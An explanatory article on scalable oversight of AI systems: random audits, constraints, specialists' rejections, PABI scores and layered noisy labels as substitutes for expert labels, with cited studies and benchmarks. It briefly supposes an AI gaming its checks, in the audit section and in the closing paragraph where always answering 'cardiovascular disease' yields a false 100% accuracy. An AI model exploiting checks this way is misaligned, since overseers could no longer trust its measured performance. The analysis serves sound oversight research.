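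In a later version of the test, the researchers added more rules. On clean scans of the documents, the new program's errors cost 108 reais per company, compared with 5,699 for the best agent. Its advantage was much smaller on poor scans, which it had trouble reading. The program also missed all 15 defects that depended on a date in an unfamiliar format, while an agent found all 15. The researchers do not regard any of these results as confirmed. Also, a rule-writer in a real company would not know in advance what kinds of defects to expect.

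Random checks against source documents can find some of the errors that no rule covers. If 5% of a company's entries lack a valid source document, a random check of 59 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% do, the same chance requires checking 299. The supervisor has to choose the entries after the system has finished, or the system could make sure those entries are correct.

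A single false entry is much harder to find this way. Checking 300 of 10,000 entries would find it only 3% of the time. If the entry is large, the supervisor can improve the odds by choosing entries with probability proportional to their amounts, which auditors call monetary-unit sampling. 59 draws then have a 95% chance of including an entry that makes up 5% of the total value, however many small entries there are.

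Constraints make random checks more effective, because an error that satisfies them has to affect several entries. In the 25-entry table of sales by region and quarter, an error that the totals miss affects at least four entries. If it affects four, a check of five random entries finds at least one of them 62% of the time. The same check would find a single wrong entry only 20% of the time, but the totals would reveal that error anyway.

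Checking documents would not expose the circular coffee trades, since both invoices are genuine. To find them, the supervisor would have to look at the two companies' books together and ask why each was buying what it had just sold.

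## How many expert labels can constraints and cheap judgments replace?

Each random check uses an expert label, because someone has to be able to settle the question. Constraints and cheap judgments can replace a set of expert labels if they measure the same thing with the same error at lower cost. The supervisor therefore needs to know the exchange rate, which is the number of cheap judgments that replace one expert label. The m/n result for reconciliation compared cheap estimates only with more cheap estimates. For multiple-choice questions, there is an exact exchange rate between cheap judgments and expert labels.

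### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

A cardiologist may be certain that a patient's disease is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such rejections to grade AI systems on questions that no single expert can answer. Each question has K options, exactly one of them right, and each option belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, a program picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in the specialist's field. A "yes" is an ordinary expert label, and a "no" rules out one option.

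A correct rejection never hits a right answer. It hits a wrong one with probability 1/(K − 1), because the rejected option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options. If A is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of rejections that its answers avoid, then

1 − q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and so A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose specialists reject one option on each of 300 four-option questions, and the AI chose the rejected option 20 times. Those 20 represent about 60 mistakes, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. The supervisor can multiply by three only because of the constraint that each question has exactly one right option, and therefore three wrong ones.

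The estimate is right on average, but it multiplies the random variation in a small count. With n rejections its variance is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, compared with A(1 − A)/n for n expert labels. Matching n expert labels therefore takes

(1 + (K − 2)/A) × n rejections.

| Options | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
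| 10 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| 16 | 29.0 | 18.5 | 15.7 |

These rates don't include "yes" answers from specialists. With four options, one question in four gets a "yes" and so produces an expert label. A supervisor who uses both the "yes" and "no" answers needs 2.2 questions per expert label when the AI is right 80% of the time. With ten options and an accuracy of 50%, using both reduces the number of questions from 17 to 6.5.

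If specialists can reliably confirm as well as reject, a supervisor grading a single system can do even better by asking the specialist whose field contains the AI's answer. The specialist's "yes" or "no" then shows whether the AI is right, so one question replaces one expert label. Specialists picked at random, however, can answer before the system exists, and supervisors can reuse their answers for any number of systems.

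### Tests on medical and financial texts

Yin and colleagues used a program to generate rejections from answer keys instead of collecting them from real specialists, so the experiments test the statistical method but not specialists' judgment. On ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, an estimate of the accuracy of OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model from 300 expert labels had a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. With 300 rejections, the standard error was 8.0 points. With roughly eleven times as many, as the formula requires, it was 2.5.

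The two tasks in the next table resemble the division of labour between specialists. For each expert label, the researchers generated K − 1 rejections. The last column combines the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its variance.

| Task | Expert labels | Rejections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting medical abstracts by type of disease | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
| Sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries | 21.7% ± 2.9 | 26.6% ± 5.9 | 22.6% ± 2.6 |

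Judging by the standard errors, adding the rejections helped as much as having about 70% more expert labels in medicine, but only 25% more in finance. The financial task had 15 rejections for every expert label, but with 16 options and an accuracy of about 20%, it takes about 70 rejections to replace one label.

Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. Two search programs, ADAS and AFlow, tried different sequences of prompts for a language model and kept those that scored well on 88 to 120 questions. Both programs, guided only by rejections, found sequences that beat seven hand-designed ones on graduate-level science questions, mathematics and the medical abstracts.

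The size of the gain is uncertain. The researchers ran each search with two scores, q and the estimated accuracy, and reported whichever did better. On the medical abstracts, ADAS reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with the estimated accuracy, but on the science questions it reached 47.2% and 42.4%, respectively. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the larger variance of the estimated accuracy. But the estimated accuracy always rises with q, so both scores rank workflows in the same order. The differences must come from chance or from how the search programs use the size of a score.

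### When a specialist rejects the right answer

The formula assumes that rejections are never wrong. Suppose a share e of them name the true option, regardless of whether the AI is right. The AI avoids such a rejection only when its own answer is wrong, which has probability 1 − A. The observed rate is then (1 − e)q + e(1 − A) instead of q, and the estimated accuracy shifts by

−e(KA − 1).

With four options, an accuracy of 80% and 5% false rejections, the estimate is 11 points too low. With ten options and an accuracy of 50%, it is 20 points too low. More rejections make the estimate more precise but do not reduce this bias.

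Specialists would have to be fairly careless, though not terrible, to produce a false-rejection rate of 5%. Out of 100 four-option questions, about 25 go to the specialist in the right field. If those specialists fail to recognise 16% of their own cases, they wrongly reject four, which is about 5% of the 79 rejections in total.

The estimate can also be 5 points too high if the specialists' false rejections all fall on questions that the AI gets wrong too, because the AI's wrong answers are then not rejected. An overestimate is more dangerous than an underestimate, and it is plausible when the same unusual cases mislead people and AI systems.

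The specialists must also choose the rejected option at random from the wrong ones. If they picked the most tempting wrong answer, they might reject the AI's answer every time it was wrong. An AI that was 80% accurate would then have q = 0.8, and the formula would estimate its accuracy as 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 40%.

A supervisor who knows e can reverse the first kind of shift by subtracting e from the estimate and dividing by 1 − Ke. In the example, (0.69 − 0.05)/0.8 gives the correct 80%. Measuring e takes some expert labels, and uncertainty about e makes the corrected estimate uncertain too, as in the constrained maximum-likelihood method for AI judges.

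### Scoring a constraint before using it

The replacement formula covers one rule and one kind of judgment. He, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Foreseeing the Benefits of Incidental Supervision*, propose a general measure called PABI, which scores a constraint or a set of imperfect labels by how much it narrows the possible labellings:

PABI = √(1 − H / ln|C|).

Here |C| is the number of labellings possible at the start, and H measures the uncertainty that remains, as the entropy of the probabilities of the remaining labellings. If those labellings are equally likely, H is the logarithm of their number. A useless source scores 0, and one that leaves a single labelling scores 1.

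In the four-option question from the first section, the rule that exactly one option is true reduces 16 possible sets of answers to four. This removes half of the uncertainty, since ln 4 is half of ln 16, and gives a PABI of 0.71. A judge who marks each option correctly 80% of the time removes only 28%, for a PABI of 0.53. The rule removes more uncertainty than the judge, although it contains no information about the particular question. Together they remove about 70%, for a PABI of 0.84.

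PABI also lets us compare missing labels with wrong ones. It is 0.89 when 20% of the labels are missing, but 0.53 when 20% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and nobody knows which. Annotators who are unsure should therefore leave a blank instead of guessing.

He and colleagues tested PABI on finding the names of people, places and other entities in text. A small network trained on about 31,000 correctly labelled words had an F-measure of 0.38, and correct labels for another 274,000 words raised this to 0.61. When the researchers replaced the additional labels with various imperfect ones, PABI had a correlation of 0.92 with the resulting improvement. The one constraint they tested was that a word can continue a name only if the word before it belongs to the same kind of name, and they tested it only in combination with missing labels.

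For labels borrowed from other collections of text, PABI's correlations with the gain were between 0.96 and 1.00, but each came from only three to five collections. Simpler measures, such as the share of wrong labels, predicted the gain about as well within any single kind of imperfect label, so PABI is useful mainly for choosing between different kinds.

PABI has two weaknesses for a supervisor. Calculating it for noisy labels requires knowing how often those labels are wrong, which usually takes some correct labels. It also doesn't measure whether the correct labelling is still among the possibilities a rule leaves, only how far the rule narrows them, so a false rule that left a single wrong labelling would get the maximum score of 1.

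### Correcting many cheap labels with a few expert ones

If no strong constraint is available, a supervisor can still use cheap labels by measuring their errors on a random sample. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) does this with three layers of labels. An AI system labels every item, people label a random sample, and an expert adjudicates a random part of that sample.

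Suppose a supervisor wants to know what share of 10,000 messages are abusive, and the AI estimates 30%. People also label 1,000 of the messages, and their estimate for those is five points lower than the AI's. An expert then labels 250 of the 1,000, and the expert's estimate for those is two points higher than the people's. The corrected estimate is 30 − 5 + 2 = 27%. Each layer corrects the average error of the one before it, so the result is right on average even if the people share a bias. Chew and Williams make the estimate more precise by using fitted predictions in place of the raw labels. Their method also works for questions such as how abuse varies between groups.

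In their experiments on simulated data and Wikipedia comments, this reduced the error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels, provided that the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, getting the same reduction from adjudicated labels alone would take roughly 23% to 45% more of them. Their main simulations had about 10,000 labels from ordinary coders and, in most cases, 1,250 from the adjudicator, so a gain in that range would make the 10,000 ordinary labels as useful as another 300 to 550 adjudicated ones.

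The guarantee depends on the expert being right and on every item having a known chance of selection. The researcher meets the second condition by setting these chances, but it fails if the expert reviews only items on which the coders disagree, because the expert then never sees errors that all the coders share.

The goal may instead be a correct label for each item. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025) keep the AI's labels for the items it is most certain about and send the rest to an expert. To choose the cut-off, they have the expert label a random sample, then use those labels to calculate an upper bound on the errors that each possible cut-off would let through. The finished dataset then has an error rate below a chosen limit, with a chosen probability such as 95%. If the AI is confident where it is wrong, the expert has to label more items, but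 the guarantee still holds.

Their proof holds however good or bad the uncertainty score is, so a broken constraint can serve as the score. In the four-option example, 51 of 100 answer sheets break the rule. If an expert redoes those, about eight wrong sheets remain. A supervisor who accepts an error rate of 10% can save about half the expert's work. A random sample of roughly 360 sheets is needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%, which makes sense for 10,000 sheets but not for 100.

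### Why faster computers do not remove the need for labels

*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) analyses how a supervisor with enough computing power might try to do without most labels. The computer trains a model on every possible labelling of n items, tests each model on a small set with correct labels, and keeps the labelling whose model scores best.

With two possible labels per item, there are 2ⁿ ways to label n items. A computer a billion times faster could handle only about 30 more items in the same time, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Even an ideal quantum search would take about 2^(n/2) steps. Makrehchi concludes that the supervisor still needs labels, constraints or other prior knowledge to narrow the search.

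The calculation applies to a search that is guaranteed to find the best labelling. In practice, methods such as internal coherence maximization find good labellings without trying every one, because a trained language model already contains much of the necessary knowledge. But search can't choose between labellings that score equally well, such as a set of answers and its exact opposite, so we still need people's votes for that.

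### From mathematical proofs to research proposals

The amount of expert work a constraint can replace varies widely between tasks. In checking a formal proof, it can replace nearly all of it. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Understanding AI, he found it with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A referee who read one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to read it.

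The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean's mathematical library, certified the proof a day later. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Programs checked the last three. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors, that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that independently written checkers accepted it.

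Only the first criterion required expert judgment. A program can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to decide whether the statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists in Lean and number theory had already vetted the library's version, which meant judging one short statement instead of 17 million lines. The program can check the rest because the rules of logic cover every step, so an invalid proof breaks at least one rule. Checking that accounts balance doesn't give the same assurance, because accounts with false entries can also balance.

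A less extreme case is finding flaws in planned experiments. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. Each pair consists of a proposal reconstructed from a published machine-learning paper and a copy with one deliberate methodological flaw. The researchers knew which version was worse because they had planted the flaw, so nobody had to label every pair. People who checked a sample judged 86% of the items valid, so the planted flaws were a far from perfect substitute for expert labels. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder proposal 77.9% of the time. Models often changed their answers when the order of the proposals changed, an inconsistency that a supervisor can detect without knowing which proposal is better.

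Constraints are least useful for deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals. (This benchmark is unrelated to the study of designers that is also called TASTE.) No known rule determines which of two proposals is better. Requiring a ranking to be transitive doesn't help, because every possible ranking of the proposals is transitive.

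Expert labels are also noisy here. Two researchers initially preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time. If each pair of proposals had a right answer and the researchers erred independently, each would be right about 62% of the time. Pairs of researchers then discussed their scores, and researchers outside the discussion agreed with 68% of the judgments that the pairs felt strongly about. Agreement rose to 77% on the 92 comparisons in the final benchmark, which kept only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five.

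Claude Fable 5 scored highest, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of these comparisons. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 comparisons, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, so these results do not show which model is best. A reader on LessWrong objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little to form a considered opinion.

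### Conditions for substitution

Cheap judgments save money only if the number needed to replace an expert label costs less than the label. *Metric Match* puts the price of an hour of an oncologist's time at $500. If an expert label costs that much, a rejection must cost less than $143 when it takes 3.5 rejections to replace a label, and less than $29 when it takes 17.

Systematic errors must be small compared with the precision the supervisor wants. In the four-option example, 5% false rejections shift the estimate by 11 points. The typical error from 14 expert labels is smaller, so no number of such rejections can replace them. With 1% false rejections, the judgments can replace at most about 330 expert labels.

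The supervisor also has to use some expert labels to verify the error rate. By the same arithmetic as in the random checks of accounts, ruling out a false-rejection rate of 5% takes 59 rechecked rejections without a mistake. Ruling out 1% takes 299, nearly as many expert labels as the rejections could replace at that rate. The check is worthwhile only if the same specialists go on to judge new sets of questions.

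A substitute can replace expert labels only if there is a right answer for it to match. The Riemann hypothesis had one, and a program could check the proof. Expert agreement on research proposals was only 77%, even after discussion and filtering, so matching the experts' labels would not guarantee good judgment.

Finally, the AI system must not be able to choose its answers to suit the check. If a cardiologist never rejected a case, an AI system trained on specialists' rejections could learn to answer "cardiovascular disease" every time. No rejection would contradict this answer, so the formula would give it an accuracy of 100%.
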